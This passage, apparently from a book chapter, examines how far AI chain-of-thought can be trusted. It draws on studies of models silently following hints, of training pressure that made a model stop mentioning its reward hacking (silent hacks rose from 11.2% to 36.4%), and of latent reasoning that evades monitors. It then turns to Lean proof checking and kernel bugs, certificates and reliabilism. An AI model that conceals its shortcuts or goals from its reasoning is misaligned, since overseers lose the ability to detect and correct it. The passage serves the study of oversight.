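In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) corrupted the mathematical reasoning of 13 models in five ways. Small models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy when the reasoning contained an arithmetic error, about 10% when it skipped steps or included a misleading suggestion, and at most 6% when it included superfluous steps. Larger models withstood arithmetic errors much better, but an auditor can't tell from this whether they corrected the errors or hardly needed the text. The small models' results are easier to interpret, because an answer that becomes wrong when the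 text is corrupted must depend on the text.

Both kinds of test compare outputs. Parcalabescu and Frank, cited in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another rather than how the model works inside. Corrupting the reasoning also requires a way to insert text into it, which a bank that runs its own model has but a customer of an outside supplier may not.

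### When a model has to write things down

The main reply to the hint studies is that their hints are too easy. A model does a limited amount of computation each time it produces a token. Copying a professor's suggestion fits easily within that limit, but a long calculation in which each stage depends on the last may not. If it doesn't, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Anyone who reads the text can see those results.

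*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tests this reply on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It compares simple hints with complex ones, which a model can follow only by working something out. A simple hint might be "The answer is the third option." A complex one might be "Divide 17 × 23 + 8 by 4, and the remainder is the number of the right option." (The sum is 399, so the remainder is 3.) The measure is

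*Δ = share of questions where the model follows the hint silently − share where it picks that option with no hint*

If a model picks the hinted option without mentioning the hint on 30% of questions, but would have picked that option on 10% of questions even with no hint, the difference (Δ) is 20 percentage points.

All eleven models followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, often without disclosing it. The 2025 finding therefore still held for these later models, though the very latest ones weren't among them. With complex hints, the rate of following without disclosure fell to near the baseline for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but it almost always disclosed them. Emmons and colleagues had found the same pattern in Google's Gemini models in 2025.

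A chain of thought can leave out a lot and still help detect certain kinds of misconduct. Researchers call this usefulness *monitorability*, meaning how well someone can identify particular aspects of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and answers.

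In the mortgage case, the reply helps with only some suspicions. Favouring the first product on a list takes no calculation, so BankGPT could do it without mentioning it in writing. Adjusting the term and deposit until an expensive product falls just under the 35% limit takes several rounds of arithmetic, which an investigator would have a good chance of finding in the text.

How much a model can do without writing isn't fixed, however. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, studied what changes it. One important factor is the *perplexity* of the base model, the model as it stands after its initial training on large amounts of text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

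*perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ)*

A model has a perplexity of 8 if it gives every correct token a probability of 1/8, and a perplexity of 4 if that probability is 1/4.

Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought, and that some architectural changes also improve this ability. They found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase *controllability*, a model's ability to control what its chain of thought contains. They acknowledge that both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without a chain of thought may still write out its steps, and a model that can control its chain of thought may have no incentive to disguise its reasoning. They still expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

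Developers want lower perplexity from pretraining, so they could make models less open without deciding to. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link between lower perplexity and chains of thought that are harder to monitor. The post also cites a news report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a *looped transformer*, which runs text through the same layers several times and so can do more work before it writes anything. In OpenAI's own tests, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

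The two lines of evidence are consistent. Any given model still has to write out its reasoning on hard enough tasks, but fewer tasks are hard enough with each generation. One version of BankGPT may have to write out an affordability calculation that its successor can do in a single pass, so the bank would have to repeat its tests whenever it changed the model. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report from the British government's AI Security Institute, also concludes that visible reasoning is likely to become a less dependable basis for oversight.

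Some researchers are developing models that use *latent* reasoning, which keeps intermediate steps as lists of numbers inside the model instead of writing them out. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) explains that an investigator could still train a detector on those numbers or use a decoder to turn them into text. It was unclear whether either method would recover what people can learn from written reasoning. The decoder's text would also need its own faithfulness test.

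### Why penalising the text is risky

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally penalised a model during training for written reasoning that revealed cheating. The penalty was for *reward hacking*, which means taking shortcuts such as writing a program that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem, but it also acted on the model's chain of thought.

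Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

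If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 1,000 hacks at the start became 1,260 by the end, and the silent ones increased from 112 to about 459. Yet anyone who tracked the problem by searching the reasoning for such terms would have concluded that it had more than halved.

In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning, and the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that penalizing the text caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run. The evidence comes from one small run, but the mechanism is easy to understand. Training strengthens whatever scored well. A model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of its reasoning, and only the second option keeps the reward that the shortcut earns.

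In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, thezvi argues that developers should train on the final result and never on the text they use to detect misbehaviour. Following this rule means giving up a possible benefit, since *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, found that mild training pressure on that text can make a model both more capable and better behaved. But according to thezvi, the same paper shows that models under enough pressure learn to hide their intentions.

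A bank could easily break the rule without meaning to. Suppose it fine-tunes BankGPT and marks down any answer whose reasoning mentions that a product is popular. The assistant may learn to keep recommending products because they are popular while writing about interest rates in its reasoning. The investigator would have had a better chance of detecting the influence of popularity by reading the original version's reasoning.

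Even developers who keep to the rule may see some of the same effect. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small model to solve puzzles and penalised it for using certain words in its final output, but did not score its reasoning. A model's reasoning influences the answer that follows, so reasoning that avoids a word makes an answer without that word more likely. Training can then reinforce that kind of reasoning along with the answer.

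It is also hard to show that accidentally grading a model's chain of thought did no harm. OpenAI discovered that some automatic graders used in training its recent models could see the chain of thought, and concluded that the effect was probably small. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees. The graders' scores hadn't changed measurably, and neither had OpenAI's monitorability score. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts.

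The review's remaining concern is rare confessions. Suppose that in 0.1% of those attempts the model mentioned a goal its developers didn't intend, and the grader marked it down each time. That would be only 15 attempts in every million, far too few to move an average. Yet the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal, which is the information an auditor would most want. The review considers this unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 3%. It also notes that Anthropic had made a similar mistake, exposing the chain of thought in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models.

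Some training on the chain of thought may be safe. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) presents a method that rewards a chain of thought for containing as much information as possible about the model's output. The method doesn't label any behaviour as bad or use feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to evade. It largely restored monitorability in models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. In models that had not been altered this way, it helped monitors predict safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks.

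That result is encouraging for people who want to predict what a model will do, but it doesn't show that a chain of thought explains what the model did. A chain of thought that reads "product 507, because of its low rate" gives complete information about which product the model recommends, even if the real cause of the recommendation was the list.

### When the provider shows only a summary

Suppliers of commercial models often show customers only a summary of the chain of thought. They have a commercial reason to withhold the full text, since a rival could use it to train a competing model. An auditor given the summary needs to test whether it matches the full chain of thought, as well as whether the chain of thought shows how the model reached its answer.

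Suppose BankGPT's supplier returns this summary: "Compared six products and chose the one with the lowest repayments." The summary omits the order of the product list. The model may have left it out of its reasoning, or it may have written "507 comes first, so start there" and the summariser dropped the remark as unimportant. The bank can't tell which happened from the summary alone. An acknowledgement rate measured on summaries therefore reflects both the model's omissions and the summariser's.

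In Young's study, a keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the full reasoning texts but in only about 28.6% of the answers that followed. A reader who saw only the answers would have missed most of the mentions. Keywords are a crude measure, however, and mentioning the hint falls short of admitting that it influenced the answer. How many mentions would remain in a summary of the reasoning depends on how the supplier produces it.

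A summary can also add things. In *Gemini Flash 2.5 Thought Summaries are often rude*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer asked Gemini for the capital of France and got a summary headed "Here's the Answer, As You Already Know", followed by complaints about how basic the question was. The summary looked like the model's own thinking because it was in the first person. The developer could not tell whether the impatient tone came from the model's reasoning or was added in the summary.

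An auditor who has only a summary of the reasoning can't test it by corrupting it. The model wrote its answer after the full text, so changing 780 to 1,040 in the summary tests nothing. Summaries also tend to omit false starts. If the model first worked out that product 507 was unaffordable, then extended the term by five years to make it affordable, a summary might include only the final calculation, even though the underwriters would have learned more from the abandoned one.

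Even if the bank logs everything it receives, it can still lack the text the answer may have depended on, because it sees only a summary of the chain of thought. Ojewale and colleagues suggest signed pointers for a supplier's log. These could also cover the full chain of thought, so that an auditor could compare it with the summary in a dispute.

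## Answers that can be checked without trusting their source

An investigator who sees only a summary of a model's reasoning may never learn how it reached its answer. For some questions this doesn't matter, because anyone can check the answer directly.

### Finding and checking

Suppose someone wants to write 8051 as the product of two smaller whole numbers. Trying each prime number in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) takes 23 divisions to find one that works, but confirming a suggested answer of "83 times 97" takes one multiplication. That check works equally well whether the suggestion came from a mathematician, a language model or a lucky guess.

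The two factors are a *certificate* for the claim that 8051 isn't prime. A certificate is extra material, supplied with an answer, that lets anyone check the answer without trusting its source. It can show that an answer is right without revealing anything about how it was produced, whereas a proof of which model ran doesn't show whether the answer is right.

P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, concerns the difference in difficulty between finding an answer and checking one. Aaronson's *P vs. NP for Dummies* informally describes it as the question of whether some problems have no method much better than trying possibilities one by one until one meets all the constraints.

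The standard example is *3-SAT*, a puzzle with a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, and 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But if somebody claims to have a setting that works, anyone can check it against each rule. Proving that no setting works is harder. A list of every failed attempt would take as long to check as the search itself, and nobody knows a type of proof that is short for every puzzle that has no solution.

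### Certifying algorithms

A *certifying algorithm* returns a certificate with every answer. For example, a program might have to seat wedding guests at two tables so that no two people who have quarrelled sit together. The program returns a seating plan if one exists, and otherwise returns a ring of quarrels with an odd number of guests, such as Ann with Ben, Ben with Cara, and Cara with Ann. Such a ring rules out a plan because neighbours in it would have to sit at different tables, and an odd number of people can't alternate all the way round. Whenever no plan exists, there is such a ring, so the program can always return one or the other.

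The program can be long and full of bugs. If it gives a wrong answer, no valid certificate for that answer exists, so the check will fail. The user still doesn't have a seating plan, but knows not to rely on the answer. The user has to trust only the argument that a valid certificate guarantees the answer, and the check itself, which is much simpler than the program.

### How Lean checks a proof

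A mathematical proof is in principle a certificate for its theorem, but published proofs skip steps that few people can fill in. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow admits that he has given up on fully understanding several famous proofs and trusts their authors and other readers instead.

*Lean* is a programming language in which people write proofs in enough detail for a computer to check them. The author first writes the *statement*, which is the claim to be proved, and then the *proof*. Lean turns the proof into a long series of small steps. Each step must be an axiom (something accepted without proof) or an earlier theorem, or follow from previous steps by one of a fixed set of rules. For example, if earlier steps establish that *n* is even and that every even number has an even square, one rule allows the step "*n*² is even".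 A small program called the *kernel* checks every step and rejects the whole proof if any fails.

The author's reliability therefore no longer matters. People, search programs and language models can all propose steps, and the kernel will reject a step that a model made up. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), calls even the part of Lean that prepares proofs for the kernel "untrusted by design" in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*.

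Such checking has become important because AI now finds so many proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow recalls that in 2022 he considered it a distant dream that an AI system would fill in the details of one of his papers and verify the proof. He adds that he failed to imagine AI would soon find the proofs too. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code, according to Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Three papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

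### What people still have to trust

The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you repeatedly halve a number when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel that made it possible to prove a contradiction, and any theorem follows from a contradiction. De Moura's team had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report that isolated the bug.

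People usually guard against such bugs by running the proof through a second checker written by someone else. Kumar's file also passed one of these, nanoda, because the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, compares the stored proofs that such checkers need to a spare car, carried on a trailer, that turns out to be broken too. Paulson, a developer of the rival system Isabelle, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used AI to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. That is some evidence for second checkers, though the mistakes came from a deliberate search, not from a proof that anyone had relied on.

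Lean's developers have since added more kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which Claude wrote under close human supervision, along with a proof that the checking method never accepts a contradiction. The official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. A bug in the compiler that turned con-leche into a working program could still make it go wrong, so there is also a version in another programming language. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), by con-leche's creator, recounts how people used the kernel to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. Some had worried that AI agents would exploit kernel bugs instead of doing the mathematics, but Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

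The software around the kernel can also mislead people. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a tiny bogus proof with Lean's blue check marks beside it. The cause was a bug in how Lean extracts pieces of text.

A reader also has to check the axioms. An author could add the theorem itself as an axiom, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof. This is easy to detect because Lean can print the axioms that a proof depends on. Most proofs need no more than three standard ones. The list can change even if the proof doesn't. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that a newer version of Lean listed an additional axiom for an unchanged one-line proof because Lean's own library had begun to use that axiom.

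The formal statement causes the most trouble, because the kernel can't check whether it means what people think it means. Fermat's Last Theorem is that *aⁿ + bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. The Xena Project gives a Lean version that looks right but uses a kind of number that includes 0. Nobody could prove that version, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes it false. A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a typing error limited the theorem to exponents both above 3 and below 3, there would be no cases to prove, and Lean would accept a trivial proof.

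An expert can spot such errors in a two-line statement. But the company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries, and its formal version depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena Project, the best evidence that these definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them.

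Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the paper's. About 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so. Artificial Wasteland checked its own 26 Lean files and found that six kernels accepted all of them, but that 13 statements on its web pages went beyond what the files proved.

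A Lean proof may also differ from the argument in the paper it accompanies. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports such a difference in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An AI system that translates a written proof into Lean can succeed by proving the theorem in another way. The Lean proof then verifies the theorem but not the paper's argument, which could still contain an unnoticed mistake. A similar problem arises when a model writes a chain of thought that it didn't use to reach its answer.

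Finally, people can check a proof themselves only if they have a powerful enough computer. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. The Xena Project blogger ran out of memory trying to compile it and succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, from 1999, states that for some number *c* above zero, every method of solving the switch puzzle, 3-SAT, with *n* switches needs at least about 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case. Many results about the difficulty of other problems depend on the assumption that it is true.

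In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated refutation with a Lean proof. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of the new method. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, it is

*2^(n · s), where s = log log n / √(log n)*

As *n* grows, *s* falls below any fixed *c*, so the hypothesis is false. But *s* falls very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when *n* is 2¹⁶ (65,536) and still 0.5 when *n* is 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits.

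When Fortnow wrote about the proof two days after the announcement, he had not verified it himself, but he considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. By then, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, and Anthropic had released its own paper. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, had also compared the Lean statement with the intended result. The statement was correct, although its running time was slightly worse than the paper's.

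Szeider also found that, on a real computer, the method never beats trying every setting, because the version with the best bound is itself an exhaustive search on every puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules. The theorem is true and important, but it doesn't help a company that needs to solve such puzzles. A certificate guarantees exactly the statement that was proved, so a buyer who wanted a faster program would have needed a proof of a different statement.

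The Lean proof did not make the result easy to understand either. According to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a report in China Science Daily (许, 2026), Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two people who proposed the hypothesis, called OpenAI's first version "completely unreadable". Impagliazzo and two colleagues prepared a more readable version before publication, and OpenAI's team planned a working group to produce one that people could follow throughout. People can also check a proof without understanding it. As a student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours checking every step of a difficult proof but could not give the intuition behind it when his adviser asked.

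### Where the seeds came from

A certificate doesn't have to be a mathematical proof. Sometimes it is enough to tell people what to compute.

Much of the internet's security uses *elliptic curves*, mathematical objects that computers use to make digital signatures. The US standards agency NIST published a set of recommended curves in 2000. Each curve was generated from a long number called a seed, which is different from the seed for a model's random draws. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. Some people suspected that the NSA had searched for seeds that gave curves it could secretly break. The best available explanation came from an NSA employee, who said the seeds were hashes of a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

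In 2023, Valsorda offered a reward for the text behind five of the seeds (*Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*). Anyone could easily check an entry by hashing the proposed sentence and comparing the result with the published seed.

Nobody found a sentence, because there wasn't one. Claude worked out that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes the procedure:

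1. Give the generator the current time, as a count of seconds since the start of 1970.
2. Take 20 bytes (160 binary digits) from it as a candidate seed.
3. Test whether the candidate gives a valid curve. If not, take the next 20 bytes.

Valsorda wrote his own program to check the claim. With the time set to 871,696,354 (early morning on 16 August 1997), the 1,842nd candidate is the published seed of P-256, one of the NIST curves. The certificate for that seed therefore consists of the procedure and these two numbers.

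Coincidence is an implausible explanation. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so even a search that tried 10,000 candidates for each second would cover fewer than 10¹² of the roughly 10⁴⁸ possible seeds. An investigator doesn't need to know how Claude found the answer or whether its written reasoning was faithful. The recomputation is better evidence than the model's account or the employee's memory, which was wrong.

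The procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda could not find out why the others were left out. Someone at the NSA could in theory have chosen among them. But even if that person could pick any second in two years and any of the first 16 valid candidates, they would have had only about a billion options (2²⁶ × 2⁴ = 2³⁰). Valsorda says that is too few to plant a backdoor of the kind people had feared.

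### Credit for a proved result

A committee of five outside experts examined OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics, exists as well-defined mathematics. In early November 2026, the committee was checking that the definitions in the Lean file matched standard usage in physics and mathematics. Its later statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), explains that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, but the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

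The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. A proof-checking kernel couldn't have detected this, because a Lean file records which library theorems each step uses but not whose paper suggested the approach, and missing credit doesn't make a proof invalid. Anyone who wants to know who deserves credit for a verified result still has to investigate its history.

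### From proofs to mortgages

Most questions that people put to an AI assistant have weaker certificates than these, or none.

| Answer | What anyone can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem with a Lean proof | Every step | Whether the statement means what people think |
| The origin of a seed | The recomputed value | Why NIST published some valid seeds and not others |
| A program with a proof | That it meets its specification on every input | Whether the specification is what users need |
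| A program with tests | Its results on the chosen inputs | Its results on all other inputs |
| A forecast | Nothing until the event | Whether one success was luck |
| A mortgage recommendation | The arithmetic and the eligibility rules | Whether the product suits the customer |

Tests are a partial certificate. Anyone can rerun them, and a single failure proves that the program and the test disagree. A pass is much weaker evidence. Suppose the bank asks an AI system for a program that approves a repayment if it is at most 35% of the customer's income, and tests it on a customer who earns 2,600 a month:

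| Repayment | Share of income | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 780 | 30% | Approve |
| 900 | about 35%, just under the limit | Approve |
| 1,040 | 40% | Reject |

A program that approves every repayment below 1,000, regardless of income, passes all three tests. It would also approve a repayment of 780 for someone who earns 1,600, almost half their income.

More tests help, especially if they are a random sample of real cases. If a program fails on a share *p* of cases, the probability that it passes *n* random tests is

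*(1 − p)ⁿ*

A program that fails on 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. After 300 passes, the bank can therefore be fairly confident that the program fails on fewer than one case in a hundred. This holds only if the sample resembles future customers and the program's author hasn't seen the test cases, since a model that has seen them can write a program that recognises them. The expected results may also be wrong, just as a formal statement can be.

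A forecast comes with nothing to check. If an assistant gives a 70% chance that interest rates will fall by June and they rise, the forecast may still have been good, because it left a 30% chance that they wouldn't fall.

Parts of the mortgage recommendation can be certified. If product 507 is a loan of 138,900 over 25 years at 4.6%, anyone with a spreadsheet can confirm that it costs about 780 a month while that rate applies. If the assistant claims that 507 has the lowest repayment of six products, a list of all six repayments is a certificate for that claim. The claim "This product suits you" can't be certified, because there is no agreed statement to prove.

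The bank could define a suitable product as the cheapest one with repayments of no more than 35% of income, and BankGPT could then attach a certificate to every recommendation. But a customer who expects to move house in two years might be better off with a more expensive product that she can leave without a fee, so a recommendation with a valid certificate could still be bad advice.

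## Trusting a model on its track record

A bank can check how a model's earlier mortgage recommendations turned out and trust the next one based on that record, even though nobody can prove that a mortgage suits a customer.

### What reliabilists mean by "process"

Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) gives the best-known philosophical version of this idea, *process reliabilism*, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) lists perception, memory and good reasoning among the reliable processes, and wishful thinking and guesswork among the unreliable ones. The success rate must be well above 50%, but the theory gives no exact threshold.

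Good evidence doesn't justify a belief unless it led to the belief. Suppose a man has a letter saying that his fixed rate ends in June, but he believes this only because he hopes to switch then. His belief is true but unjustified. Sound reasoning from an unjustified starting point doesn't justify the conclusion either. If an employee carelessly typed an income limit into the catalogue, a conclusion drawn from that limit isn't justified.

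The word "process" has two meanings here, which can cause confusion. Goldman uses it for a whole way of forming beliefs, which he judges by how often it succeeds. People form justified beliefs by sight without knowing how eyes work. In BankGPT's case, this kind of process is the assistant as a whole. Ought, which objects to relying on outcomes, uses the word for a series of steps that people understand. Someone who says "I trust the process" may therefore mean either that the assistant has been right 98 times out of 100 or that each of its steps makes sense.

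### Computational reliabilism

Computers carry out far more steps than anyone can check. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) therefore adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations and called the result *computational reliabilism*. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extended it to machine learning. On this account, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable system generated it. A system is reliable if its outputs are true, or at least scientifically valid, most of the time.

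Durán defines reliability as a tendency to give good results across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet, which makes it more than a list of past successes. Nobody can observe a tendency directly, so people have to infer it from *reliability indicators*. Durán describes three types, which the last column of the table applies to the bank.

| Type of indicator | Durán's example | What the bank could look for |
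|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Comparing predictions of how a disease will progress with the records of earlier patients | Agreement between the assistant and the underwriters |
| Scientific practice | Building known relations between drugs, genes and diseases into a system that searches for treatments | Whether mortgage specialists checked how the assistant treats income and debt |
| Social scrutiny | Debate among researchers about a drug the system proposed | Challenges from regulators, advisers and customers |

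The system in the last two rows is BenevolentAI, which proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Another researcher objected that the drug blocks signals the body uses to fight viruses and could harm patients with weak immune systems. The team behind the proposal largely agreed, and research on the drug continued. Durán counts this exchange as part of what makes the system reliable, because it established when people could accept its results.

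Durán wants several types of indicator because a good score can mislead. In 2016, the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate "criminals" from "non-criminals" by their faces. It reached an AUC of 0.954, which means that, given a random photograph from each group, it ranked the two correctly about 95% of the time. Durán still calls it unreliable because who counts as a criminal depends on laws, courts and social conditions, which the system did not take into account.

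That verdict seems right, but Durán acknowledges that the theory gives no rule for weighing the indicators when they conflict. A bank with excellent test results and a dissatisfied regulator could not use it to work out whether BankGPT is reliable. Some indicators also require looking inside the system. For example, a specialist can't confirm that the developers implemented the lending rules correctly without seeing the implementation.

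### The regress objection

Durán also argues that transparency can't justify an algorithm's output. Durán, in *Hacia una epistemología de algoritmos*, gives two objections, a regress and bootstrapping, and concludes that people should abandon transparency as a way of justifying outputs. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, set out the regress, which runs roughly as follows:

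1. To justify an opaque model's output by transparency, a person uses a second program that displays how the model reached it.
2. The display helps only if the person is justified in believing that it represents the model correctly.
3. The second program is opaque too.
4. Justifying it takes a third program, which needs a fourth, and so on without end.

The third premise is not always true. One reply that Durán lists in *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science* is to use a model that people can read directly. A formula that adds up weighted income, debts and deposit needs no second program to interpret it. Another reply is to use a simple interpreting tool. LIME, for example, explains one prediction by fitting a simple formula to the model's behaviour on similar inputs. Anyone can read the formula, and people can test whether it matches the model. If the formula implies that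 BankGPT would drop product 507 for a customer who earned 500 less, an investigator can lower the income by 500 and check whether BankGPT drops the product.

Testing also gives a reason to reject the fourth premise, because a person can trust an interpreting tool that has passed many such tests even if it doesn't show its workings. This concedes something to Durán, since trust in the tool then rests on its track record. But the concession only shows that people should test explanations before relying on them, which is a much weaker conclusion than that they should abandon explanations.

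Computational reliabilism faces its own regress. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, point out that computational reliabilism asks people to give reasons for thinking a system reliable, which Goldman's theory does not. If the bank's reason is that the underwriters agreed with BankGPT, someone can ask why the underwriters deserve trust. The chain of reasons has to stop somewhere, and a formula that anyone can read seems at least as good a place to stop as an expert's verdict.

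### The bootstrapping objection

Durán's other objection is that transparency lets an algorithm vouch for itself:

1. Transparency supports an output by pointing to the operations inside the algorithm that produced it.
2. Whether those operations give correct outputs is what the person wanted to know.
3. A source can't establish its own reliability.
4. So pointing to the operations doesn't justify the output.

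Durán illustrates this with *saliency maps*, which mark the parts of an image that contributed to a classification. For a photograph of a husky, a program can produce one map for the label "Siberian husky" and another for "transverse flute". The maps alone give no reason to prefer the first label. Someone who accepts that label because its map highlights the dog's face is relying on what they already know about dogs.

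The argument counts against accepting an answer because its explanation looks sensible, but not against searching the explanation for faults, because a source can give evidence against itself. For example, one classifier mistook a husky for a wolf because there was snow in the background. Once people could see that it relied on snow, they had good reason to distrust it, even for pictures it had labelled correctly. Durán replies that such mixed approaches rely more on knowledge from outside the algorithm than on its inner logic. That may be true, but nobody could have applied that knowledge without first finding out about the snow.

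Philosophers also object that reliabilism permits bootstrapping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Vogel's example of Roxanne, a driver who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows, although she has no prior reason to trust it. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right. After many readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. If the gauge works, every step uses a process that reliabilists accept. But she hasn't tested the gauge, because her method could never have revealed an error.

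A track record is useful only if whoever judges the results can disagree with the system. A bank would repeat Roxanne's mistake if it had BankGPT's own model grade BankGPT's recommendations, because a thousand passing grades would mainly show that the model's grades are consistent with its recommendations.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone discovered how it works, and they still prescribe lithium to steady patients' moods without a settled explanation. They rely on evidence that the treatments help. Convincing explanations have sometimes led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because their theory of the disease implied that this would stop it returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that less drastic surgery worked as well.

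This is a strong argument against demanding an explanation for every medical AI system. If an opaque system detects more tumours than a readable one, insisting on the readable one means more patients die. But the comparison supports trusting AI only to the extent that the testing is comparable. A clinical trial assigns patients to treatments at random and measures an outcome such as survival, whereas a bank that counts satisfied customers does neither. A supplier can also replace a model overnight, while aspirin will be the same substance next year. And even though lithium has worked in the past, doctors still test patients' blood because they know that too much of it is poisonous.

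Even a reliable answer may not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma argue that a trustworthy diagnosis doesn't by itself justify a treatment, because someone still has to consider what is desirable for the patient. A mortgage adviser likewise has to ask whether the customer plans to move house.

Scientists may also want an explanation for reasons other than deciding whether to believe a result. Meskhidze's chapter in the same book as Durán's essay discusses machine learning for astrophysics with physical laws built into the program, and puts more emphasis on transparency and interpretability. An opaque program with an excellent record may predict what will happen without helping an astronomer understand why.

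### What a clean record shows

Suppose auditors pick *n* recommendations at random, check each one independently and find no failures. As with random software tests, a system with a true failure rate of *p* produces such a clean record with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

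After 1,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, so the record is compatible with 3,000 failures in a million decisions. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the record can't show that. The auditors would need about three million clean trials to lower the bound to one failure in a million.

A few failures raise the bound quickly:

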